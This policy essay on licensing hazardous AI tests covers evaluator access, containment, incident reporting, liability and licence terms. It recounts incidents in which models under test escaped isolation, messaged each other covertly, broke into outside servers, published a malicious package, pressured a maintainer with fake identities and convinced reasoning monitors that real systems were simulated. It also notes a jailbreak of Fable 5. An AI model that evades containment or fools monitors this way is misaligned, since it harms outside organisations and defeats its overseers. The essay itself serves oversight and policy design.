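Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with different publication rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. The top tier, which only METR has reached, gives evaluators access close to an employee's and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

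These terms are more generous than what companies wanted earlier. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR had proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The company can still change the tiers, and at the lowest one an embarrassing finding may never be published.

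Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Publishing evidence lets rival companies learn which safety methods work, since they can't easily share such details in private, and it brings in scientists who have no stake in moving fast. It also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If every evaluator published only "the risk is low", outsiders couldn't tell which ones were careless, and companies could choose those.

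The argument has limits, because a full account of the hacking test would include 25 working attacks. METR itself left its prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face incident. The team could publish its methods, its scores and the types of flaw without the attacks.

Public laboratories need publication rules as much as private ones. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the developer would get a formal report and Congress would get an annual plan that analysed the results, but the department would not have to publish either. Since the testing could be classified, voters might never learn that a model had failed. A law could require an unclassified summary of each test within a fixed time, giving the model's name, the questions asked and the overall result.

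Licensed outsiders should have the right to publish by default. The team would send its draft to the regulator and the developer, who would have 30 days to request the removal of specific dangerous details or trade secrets. The regulator would decide on these requests, and if it did not act in time, the team could publish. This would be a bad rule for approving dangerous tests, but it is reasonable for papers, provided that working attacks are left out automatically. The team would mark each omission in the paper and state whether the conclusions depended on the missing material.

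## Containment and incident reporting

In the second half of 2026, three AI companies and a British government laboratory disclosed that models under test had attacked outsiders' computers. As in the laboratory's hacking test, the testers had told a model to break into something and switched off some of its safeguards. Nobody intended the tests to harm a real organisation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

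In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. One was an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared an internal service for installing software. The models got online through previously unknown flaws in that service.

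Copies of the models that were supposed to work alone also used the service to leave each other messages. Once online, they looked for the answers to their tasks on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it.

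OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model using the message system and getting onto the internet, but the managers who handled later security incidents didn't know how significant this was. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the on-call staff's decision to let the run continue. On July 5, after the software service crashed, OpenAI discovered that models had taken control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the models were back online the next day.

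Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. After another alarm on July 19, OpenAI investigated further and realised on July 20 that its own models were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

### Three developers and one evaluator

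OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, all in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

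In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed online for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it identified the target as real and stopped.

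This search missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in Irregular's environments, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but after a fuller study it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they had been reckless.

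Other developers also had problems in Irregular's environments. OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access there and broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). When one of Meta's models exploited a flaw in an outside service, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also altered the victim's internal systems.

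### A test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

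| Test | Who noticed | Time until discovery | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Nine days after the first break-in | Two layers of network isolation; automatic monitoring of models' reasoning |
| Anthropic, four cases | Staff searching old records | Up to three months for the first three; about seven for the fourth | Closer monitoring; requirements for outside partners that test without safeguards |
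| AISI, July test | Its security team, from unusual outgoing data | Up to three days | Internet access only with a specific reason; live monitoring |

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything the model does and an alignment check that it must pass before internal use. Independent testers still found the model going beyond its permitted scope, Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Companies also disclosed further breaches during tests that month, including breaches of government websites.

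### Conditions before the test

A licence should require isolation from live networks, and someone who did not build the environment should check it before the model starts. A simple check is to try to reach the internet from the test machines and confirm that every attempt fails. This would probably have prevented all the cases in Irregular's environments, where the connection was open. Because three developers used the same contractor, one inspection could have helped all of them.

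OpenAI's machines would have passed that check, since they had no direct internet connection. For hazardous tests, a licence would also have to ban any service that the test machines share with connected systems. The laboratory could load the software it needs and then seal the machines. OpenAI has since removed the shared service from its test environment. The laboratory should also repeat the check after every repair, because OpenAI's models got out again within two days of the rebuild. The UK institute would have failed the check on purpose, so it would have had to request an exception and explain why its test needed the internet.

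The licence should also require the laboratory to keep the weights where the test machines can't reach them, and to have two people approve any transfer. These rules guard against a model reaching the weights, which would be a worse accident than the break-ins above. On July 19, models gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a model that can do that might also reach weights stored nearby. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage. The rules would not have stopped any of the break-ins, because the models did not need their own weights to attack other systems.

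The tasks and instructions in a test matter as much as the network it runs on. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that OpenAI's models discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved. The UK institute set up some of its runs wrongly, so the model found no permitted solution. A licence could require the laboratory to confirm that each task is solvable, or to let the model stop and report that it is stuck. The instructions should also list what the model may and may not attack. None of Anthropic's four prompts did so, and according to Out-Law, the UK institute had not told its models what they were forbidden to do online.

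Clear instructions help some models more than others. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unmistakable. Written limits are easy to add and worth having, but a licence should not count them as containment.

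### Conditions during the test

Limits on tools and running copies would have addressed the Hugging Face case best, because many copies there shared discoveries that one copy might never have made. Running each copy on a separate machine, with no common storage, would have removed the message system. In the UK test, one model left public instructions that later runs found and used, so a limit on copies would also have needed a ban on outside storage. Anthropic's cases each involved a model working alone, so a limit on copies would have changed nothing.

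Limits on running time are harder to set. OpenAI found that the longer its models worked on a task, the more likely they were to test the limits of their environment, but hard tasks take time. In a later UK test, described below, the best model's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours, so a 10-hour limit would have turned at least half of them into failures. The laboratory's plan allows two hours per flaw, which might make its model look much weaker than it is.

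Full logging would have helped in every case, but mostly afterwards. Anthropic could not have found a January intrusion in August without the transcripts it had kept, but nobody had read them carefully before then. The licence should therefore also require live monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

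Software that reads a model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its old cases, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitors accepted this. A second monitor should watch network traffic, which doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. The UK institute noticed its own incident this way.

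The laboratory should have to show that it can stop a test quickly. The UK institute ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the July 19 alarm, but staff did not report until July 23 that they had shut down all work with that family of models, and on July 29 they found one more version still in use. OpenAI is now building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once. An inspector could order an unannounced practice shutdown and time it.

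A shutdown helps only if somebody orders it, and in Anthropic's cases nobody knew there was anything to stop. Shutting down a model also can't undo what it has already done elsewhere. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package would have been infected even if Anthropic had switched the model off a minute later.

Each licence should name a person who must see every alarm and has the authority to end the test. At OpenAI, one team saw the problem in May, on-call staff assessed the alarm in June, and other people handled the crash in July. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so a rule like this would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in if it had covered that alarm.

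The named person should also sign for any safeguard that the laboratory switches off. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta in August to raise concerns about how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests. When a contractor runs the test, both companies should name someone, because Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the same network.

### Notices and reports

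The people whose systems a model has attacked should be told first. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24 and notified the two organisations it could reach on July 27. Neither had noticed anything, so for those three days they did not know to change their passwords. A licence could require the holder to notify victims within 24 hours of identifying them, and let the regulator help when the holder can't reach one. This would have done little for Hugging Face, which knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

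Reports to the regulator need a deadline and a rule for when the clock starts. Vietnam's 72-hour deadline runs from when a company confirms what happened. By that measure OpenAI was prompt, because it went public a day after linking its models to the break-in. If the clock had started at the first sign that a model was trying to get past its limits, a regulator would have heard about the June 27 alarm before any outsider was hurt. Starting at the first sign is better, although it will produce many reports about events that turn out to be harmless.

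Early reports will also contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first explanation did. The holder should send a short notice within 24 hours with the facts it has, then a full account within, say, 60 days, including any corrections. None of this would work under a law with the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing if a court read the exception to cover everything that starts in a test.

One report should lead to others. Anthropic looked through its records only because OpenAI had published what happened, and it found cases up to three months old. A regulator that received the first report could order every licence holder to search its logs for the same problem.

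### Realism against isolation

Stricter isolation makes a test safer but can make its result less accurate. A model with no connection can't download tools or search for recent research, and a simulated company has no real employees to deceive. If the model scores badly for those reasons, a regulator could approve a model that is more dangerous than the test suggested. The UK institute left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. It had judged the risk of doing so acceptable with earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

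Simulations can also lead models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Hacking tests often contain realistic details, and the instructions in Anthropic's tests told the models that everything was simulated. When the models encountered real companies, they often reasoned that the companies were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 even took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. The more realistic the simulation, the harder it is for a model to tell from its surroundings that the isolation has failed, so realistic simulations need stronger isolation than crude ones.

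Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers who built ExploitGym, expected models to cheat and included a way to detect it. But earlier cheating had stayed inside the test environment. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that He now wants evaluations to account for models leaving their intended route, and more secure software for running the evaluations.

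### A hard test with no live targets

In December the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate parts, for office work, management and research, with automated defences. The builders did not deliberately plant a way in. A model started on a machine with network access but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research part. The researchers told it this goal but gave it no hints.

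Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying that all the runs took place with the internet off. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute also monitored the models separately to keep them within the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median successful run cost $168.

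A sealed test can measure a very high level of skill. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations, and nobody outside the test was at risk.

Even so, a wrongly configured router gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. This error only made the result harder to interpret, whereas a configuration error in Irregular's environments had led to attacks on real companies. That difference is the best argument for sealing a test, since people will keep making such errors.

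Results on Zero Energy could overstate or understate a model's ability to attack a real company. The network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and the institute had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Both made the task easier than a break-in at a well-defended company. However, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute regards the results as a minimum, and larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. The results are weak evidence about companies that rely on cloud services, because the simulated network had none.

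Tests like this also become outdated quickly. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Few universities could spend five months building a network that might be useful for only one generation of models, so a public laboratory should build these networks and lend them to licence holders.

Some questions will still require tests on real systems. Companies already hire people to attack their networks under written agreements, and a licence could allow a model to do the same to named organisations that have consented. The test machines would be able to connect only to those organisations' systems. This would be safer than open internet access, but it could still harm organisations that had not consented. If a model planted malicious code in software that a consenting company shares with others, the code could spread to companies that did not know about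 the test.

A model that can break into a hardened network with no planted vulnerability might also break through the software that isolates test machines. For the most capable models, a regulator should therefore prefer test machines with no physical connection to other systems.

### Who pays for the damage

Suppose the owners of the 15 systems affected by Mythos 5's package had each spent $5,000 investigating it. The total cost would be $75,000, but few owners would sue over $5,000, particularly against a company with good lawyers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may end in penalties but no compensation for the victims.

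Under ordinary negligence law, victims who sued would have to show that somebody was careless. The developer could blame the contractor that set up the network, and the contractor could blame the developer for switching off the safeguards. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI ran the test itself, but it could still have blamed the maker of the flawed software, or the people who had left valid passwords on public websites. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible, which is a good principle for the law as well.

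The licence holder should pay for harm to outsiders whether or not it was careless, and recover what it can from its contractors. American courts already apply roughly this rule to companies that use explosives, because a neighbour can't judge how carefully someone handled the dynamite and gets nothing from the blast. An outsider is in the same position when a model attacks from inside a private laboratory. The holder should also carry insurance, as Vietnam requires for some risky systems, and offer a simple claims procedure so that an owner with a $5,000 loss doesn't need a lawyer.

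Developers will want the licence to protect them from such claims. They can argue that an official approved the plan and that a company which followed it did everything society asked. But the official sees mainly what the applicant describes. A plan for OpenAI's July test would have accurately described machines with no direct internet access, and a regulator might well have approved it. If approval moved the cost to Hugging Face, the developer would have less reason to look for the flaw that the official missed. A court could count compliance with the licence in the holder's favour when it considers punishment, but shouldn't reduce compensation because of it.

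A stronger objection is that full liability would discourage disclosure. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and the two victims it reached had not noticed the attacks. A company that expects to pay for whatever it finds might search less thoroughly. The law could cut fines sharply for licence holders who report quickly, and treat a failure to search or report as a separate and more serious offence. Compensation would stay the same either way, because the victim's loss doesn't depend on how the attack came to light.

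Insurance may not cover a very large accident, and developers may then ask the government to cover the rest. Experimental rocket permits come without such help and are a useful precedent. A company that can't insure a test or pay for the damage it is likely to cause should run a smaller test.

Anyone harmed by a test at an American national laboratory could sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. A law that sets up testing at public laboratories should therefore let outsiders bring claims on the same terms as they would against a company.

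## How long a licence lasts and how it ends

Officials write a licence using what they know at the time, and in AI that knowledge goes out of date quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, which the table works out for five licence terms. The last two columns use slower doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, of 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days over the whole record.

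| Length of licence | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | If it takes 131 days | If it takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 100 | 48 | 13 |

The choice of growth rate makes little difference for a three-month licence, but a regulator that grants a two-year licence could face 13-fold to 100-fold growth.

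### What the doubling measures

METR researchers introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it usually works much faster. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which have answers that testers can check.

Most of these tasks involve software and research. METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. One leading model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

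The horizon also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Two models with the same horizon could differ in whether they know how to make a pathogen or would try to get out of a test. The horizon is more relevant to the laboratory's hacking test, because a break-in, like METR's tasks, has a clear result.

Progress on less tidy work may be slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That implies a horizon of about three hours on real research, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. If so, a regulator worried mainly about automated research could allow somewhat longer licence terms than the first column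 suggests.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

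### A fixed model in a changing setting

A licensed model can become more capable while its weights stay the same, because the tools around it improve. Suppose the laboratory's model breaks into 25 of the 40 repaired programs. Two months later, someone publishes a better program for running AI agents, which lets the model keep notes and return to failed ideas. The model now breaks into 33 without further training. The licence should therefore name the versions of the tools as well as the weights, and require notice of major tool upgrades.

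Models outside the laboratory also improve. If the licensed model's time horizon is three times that of the best public model, public models will catch up in about 5.7 months at the current rate. Keeping the licensed model's general abilities secret is then less useful. Security around the model may need to become stricter in the meantime, because thieves will have better models to help them break in.

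A laboratory may develop a successor to a licensed model before the licence expires. The Indian Express dates the first of Anthropic's three unreleased models to July, and a six-month licence for that model would still have been in force when both successors arrived.

### A date, a list of experiments or a discovery

A calendar date is the easiest term to enforce, and lawmakers have usually chosen one, from six months for the EU's real-world tests to two years for California's self-driving cars. But a date isn't tied to how long the work takes. The 40 attacks take 80 hours of model time, which is less than four days on one machine. Under a 90-day licence, the laboratory could lawfully keep a hacking model for more than 86 days after finishing them. If a network fault stopped work for two months, though, 90 days might be too few, and staff would be tempted to rush the last tests.

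A licence that ends with the last listed experiment avoids that gap, but the laboratory could keep it for years by leaving one attack unfinished. The licence also needs a rule about repeats, because an attack interrupted by a power cut shouldn't count as a result. Allowing three attempts at each flaw would cap the work at 120 attempts, or 240 hours.

Ending a licence when the laboratory finds a dangerous ability would respond directly to the risk, but it would stop the experiment just when the results became important, before anyone had checked them. It would also discourage the laboratory from testing thoroughly. If the licence ended at 31 successes, staff would have a reason to give the model poor instructions.

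A model that succeeds on 70% of such attacks would average 28 out of 40, but by chance it would reach 31 or more about one time in five. A trigger based on METR's measure would be even less precise. If the licence ended when a model's measured horizon reached 40 hours, and the measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate, the frontier horizon takes 4.3 months to grow by that factor, which is longer than the licence lasts.

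People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one that Anthropic set for itself, the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. In November, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, almost exactly at the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

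If a licence had depended on that line, nobody could have said what day it ended. Anthropic had redacted too much for outsiders to check, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's review took 11 weeks, and the time horizons of frontier models grow by about 60% in that time.

By the time its models reached the capability threshold, Anthropic planned to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. It didn't plan to stop work at that point. A licence could likewise use capability findings to tighten its conditions.

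For the hacking test, the licence could end 90 days after the first attack or 14 days after the last listed attack, whichever came first. If the model broke into more than 30 programs, the laboratory would tell the regulator within 24 hours and would not start any new kind of experiment. While it waited for a decision, it could repeat a sample of the attacks under stricter containment to rule out luck.

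### The clock on the regulator

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before first releasing a model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

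The review could be extended once, by 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

This would replace a voluntary arrangement. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners. His order ruled out compulsory licensing.

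Because the bill concerns release, the laboratory could run its hacking test without asking the NSA. A testing regulator might still copy the bill's time limits for review. By METR's measure, frontier AI capability grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by nearly half in 60, so the results of an 80-hour test would still be useful after the longest possible review.

### When the regulator doesn't answer

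It is harder to decide what happens when an office misses the deadline. Suppose the office can finish eight reviews in the 60 days that the bill allows, and 12 applications arrive in one week. It will not review four of them in time.

If the office's silence counts as consent, those four tests go ahead, and a developer that knows the office is overloaded can send in its riskiest plan during the rush. If it counts as refusal, harmless experiments are held up by other applications. An official who dislikes a laboratory can also block it by not replying, which leaves the laboratory with no written decision to appeal.

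Some invented figures show when silence should mean consent and when it should mean refusal. Suppose waiting costs the laboratory $200,000 a month in idle staff and machines, and a harmful escape would cost outsiders $100 million. On sealed machines the chance of an escape might be 1 in 10,000, so starting without a review has an expected cost of $10,000, and consent by silence is much cheaper than a month's delay. With an internet connection the chance might be 1 in 100, which raises the expected cost to $1 million, so a review that would catch the problem is worth waiting up to five months for. If a failed test could release a model that nobody can recall, no one can put a believable figure on the damage, and silence should always mean refusal.

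The regulator could also choose a default between the two. Once the deadline passed, the laboratory could begin the mildest part of its plan, perhaps attacks on ten of the flaws using sealed machines and standard tools, while the rest of the plan waited. The office would have to explain the delay in writing.

Applicants can abuse deadlines as well. A laboratory could leave the network diagram out of its application and hope that officials don't notice in time. The deadline period should therefore start only when the application is complete, and the regulator should have one week to list everything that is missing. Without that one-week limit, officials could keep restarting the period by asking for one more document.

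The Hawley and Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate does not need a deadline for a decision, because it would require a model to undergo testing but not to pass.

### Pausing, narrowing and revoking

A regulator that can only revoke a licence will hesitate to act on weak evidence, so it also needs the power to narrow a test or pause it, as the FDA does with a clinical hold. In the hacking test, if copies of the model started leaving each other messages through a shared tool, the regulator could ban the tool and let the remaining attacks run one at a time.

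The emergency order proposed in the FRONTIER Act is a harsher kind of pause. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The same section could hamper a testing regulator, because it would make the emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If another agency paused a licensed test because the model seemed about to escape, the licence holder could argue that the agency had no power to do so. A law on testing licences should state that a pause under the licence's own terms is separate from an emergency order.

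The 90 days should keep running during a pause if the holder broke the rules, since otherwise a breach would not shorten its testing time. If the regulator acted on a false alarm, it should give the lost days back.

Revocation for misconduct should have different consequences from revocation for danger. A laboratory that lied about its containment should be barred from reapplying for some years. If a laboratory's model turned out to be more dangerous than anyone expected, the laboratory has done nothing wrong and should be able to reapply with a better plan, because punishing it would encourage laboratories to hide alarming results.

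### Weights and copies

If the law bans possession, a laboratory that still had the weights on a disk when its licence ended would commit an offence. The licence should therefore include a winding-up period of perhaps 30 days, during which the laboratory could store the model but not run it. The security conditions would stay in force until the end of that period.

The laboratory would first have to list the copies of the model. Besides the main file, there may be backups, snapshots saved during training, the version without refusal training, and copies at a cloud provider or an outside tester. The list should also include models trained on the licensed model's answers, because they may have picked up much of its skill and deleting the original doesn't affect them.

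No inspector can prove that every copy of a model is gone. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can compare the list of copies with the access records, check how much data left the building, and use a digital fingerprint to search the laboratory's disks for the exact file. This search is easy to defeat, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

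Encryption gives better assurance if the laboratory uses it from the first day. The laboratory would store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key inside a tamper-resistant device. When the licence ended, staff would destroy the key while an inspector watched, making every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. This fails if somebody saved an unencrypted copy while the model was running.

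American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos and confirm the deletion in writing. Written confirmation is weak proof, but prosecutors can bring charges over a false one. For a hazardous model, the law should also criminalise keeping a secret copy and protect employees who report one.

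The laboratory should delete the model unless someone has given a reason to keep it. After an accident, investigators may need to run the model again to find out why it behaved as it did, and later researchers may want to repeat a surprising result. In these cases, the laboratory could keep one encrypted copy and split the key with the regulator, so that neither could open the file alone.

### Test records

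Records should be kept much longer than the licence lasts. Anthropic's January break-in came to light only in August, so deleting everything at the end of a 90-day licence would have destroyed the evidence in April. Five years would be a reasonable minimum for transcripts and network logs, with working attacks kept encrypted.

The regulator should hold its own copy of the results, because a company may lose its records when it goes bankrupt or changes owners, or may destroy them to hide something.

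### Why expiry shouldn't lead to release

When a licence expires, the ban should apply again in full. If expiry gave a laboratory the right to release its model, the laboratory could get that right by waiting, whatever the tests had found. For example, a laboratory whose model had broken into 38 of the 40 programs would have a strong reason to stop testing and wait.

The American AI Security Act shows how this could happen by accident. If a testing licence ended on the day the developer applied to release the model, and the NSA then failed to finish its review within 60 days, the developer could release a model that no official had approved at either stage. A law that allows release when a review runs late should still require a written decision for any model whose licensed tests triggered a warning.

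Developers still have a good reason to accept a licence on these terms, because the test results could support a later application to release the model. If a developer brought the NSA results that another regulator had already checked, the reviewers could save much of their 30 days.

For the results to be credible, the laboratory should state before the test what it will measure and what would count as a bad result, and hand over every run, including failures. The regulator should record the tested version's fingerprint so that reviewers can check whether the developer is applying to release the same version.

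Older test results should count for less. If the application comes six months after the test, the laboratory could rerun ten of the 40 attacks with the newest tools. Similar scores would suggest that the old results are still valid. If the model did much better than before, it would need a full new test.

### Endless renewals

Developers will also want to renew. Each application can look like a small extension of something already approved, but a 90-day licence renewed seven times lasts about two years, and by the end the laboratory would be using the model rather than testing it.

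OpenAI's own figures show how strong the temptation would be. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. At that rate, a supervised trial with 50 engineers would give a company about $7.6 million worth of AI work over the roughly 63 working days in a 90-day licence. With that much to gain, a company could easily find new questions to study.

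To renew a licence, a laboratory should therefore have to name a specific question that the earlier tests left open and submit full results from the previous term. The number of users should not rise unless the regulator has found a reason in the logs. The licence should end unless the regulator renews it. The Great American AI Act's override of state laws would similarly lapse after three years unless Congress reauthorised it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the regulator is late with a renewal decision, the laboratory could keep the weights in locked storage while it waits.

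A licence should also have a maximum total length, including renewals. A limit of nine months for one set of weights would allow the original term and two renewals. By then, a model that started three times ahead of the public frontier would probably have fallen behind it. If public models had the same dangerous skills, the regulator could apply the same rules to the licensed model as to them.

Universities could object that nine months is too short, since a small group may take half that time to hire someone and build a secure test environment. The regulator could start the licence period at the first run, as in the hacking licence, so that preparation wouldn't count. For slow studies, it could limit hours of model time instead of months. A university that runs one copy for ten hours a week would use about 1,000 hours in two years, while a company running 1,000 copies would use that many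 in an hour.

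## Who grants licences and what limits their power

An official who can permit a test can also refuse one, out of caution or for improper reasons. In the summer of 2026, the US government decided who could use two companies' newest models, although no licensing law existed. Those decisions mostly concerned releases, but a testing regulator would have the same kind of power and need the same limits.

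### Permission without a statute

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made government review of new models voluntary. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit to develop or release a model. But this disclaimer applies only to that part, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

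Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected security partners. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

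The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials had used this power fairly regularly for chips bound for China, but never so broadly.

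According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reasons, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same code, including its small, older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though other researchers with the report could easily check it.

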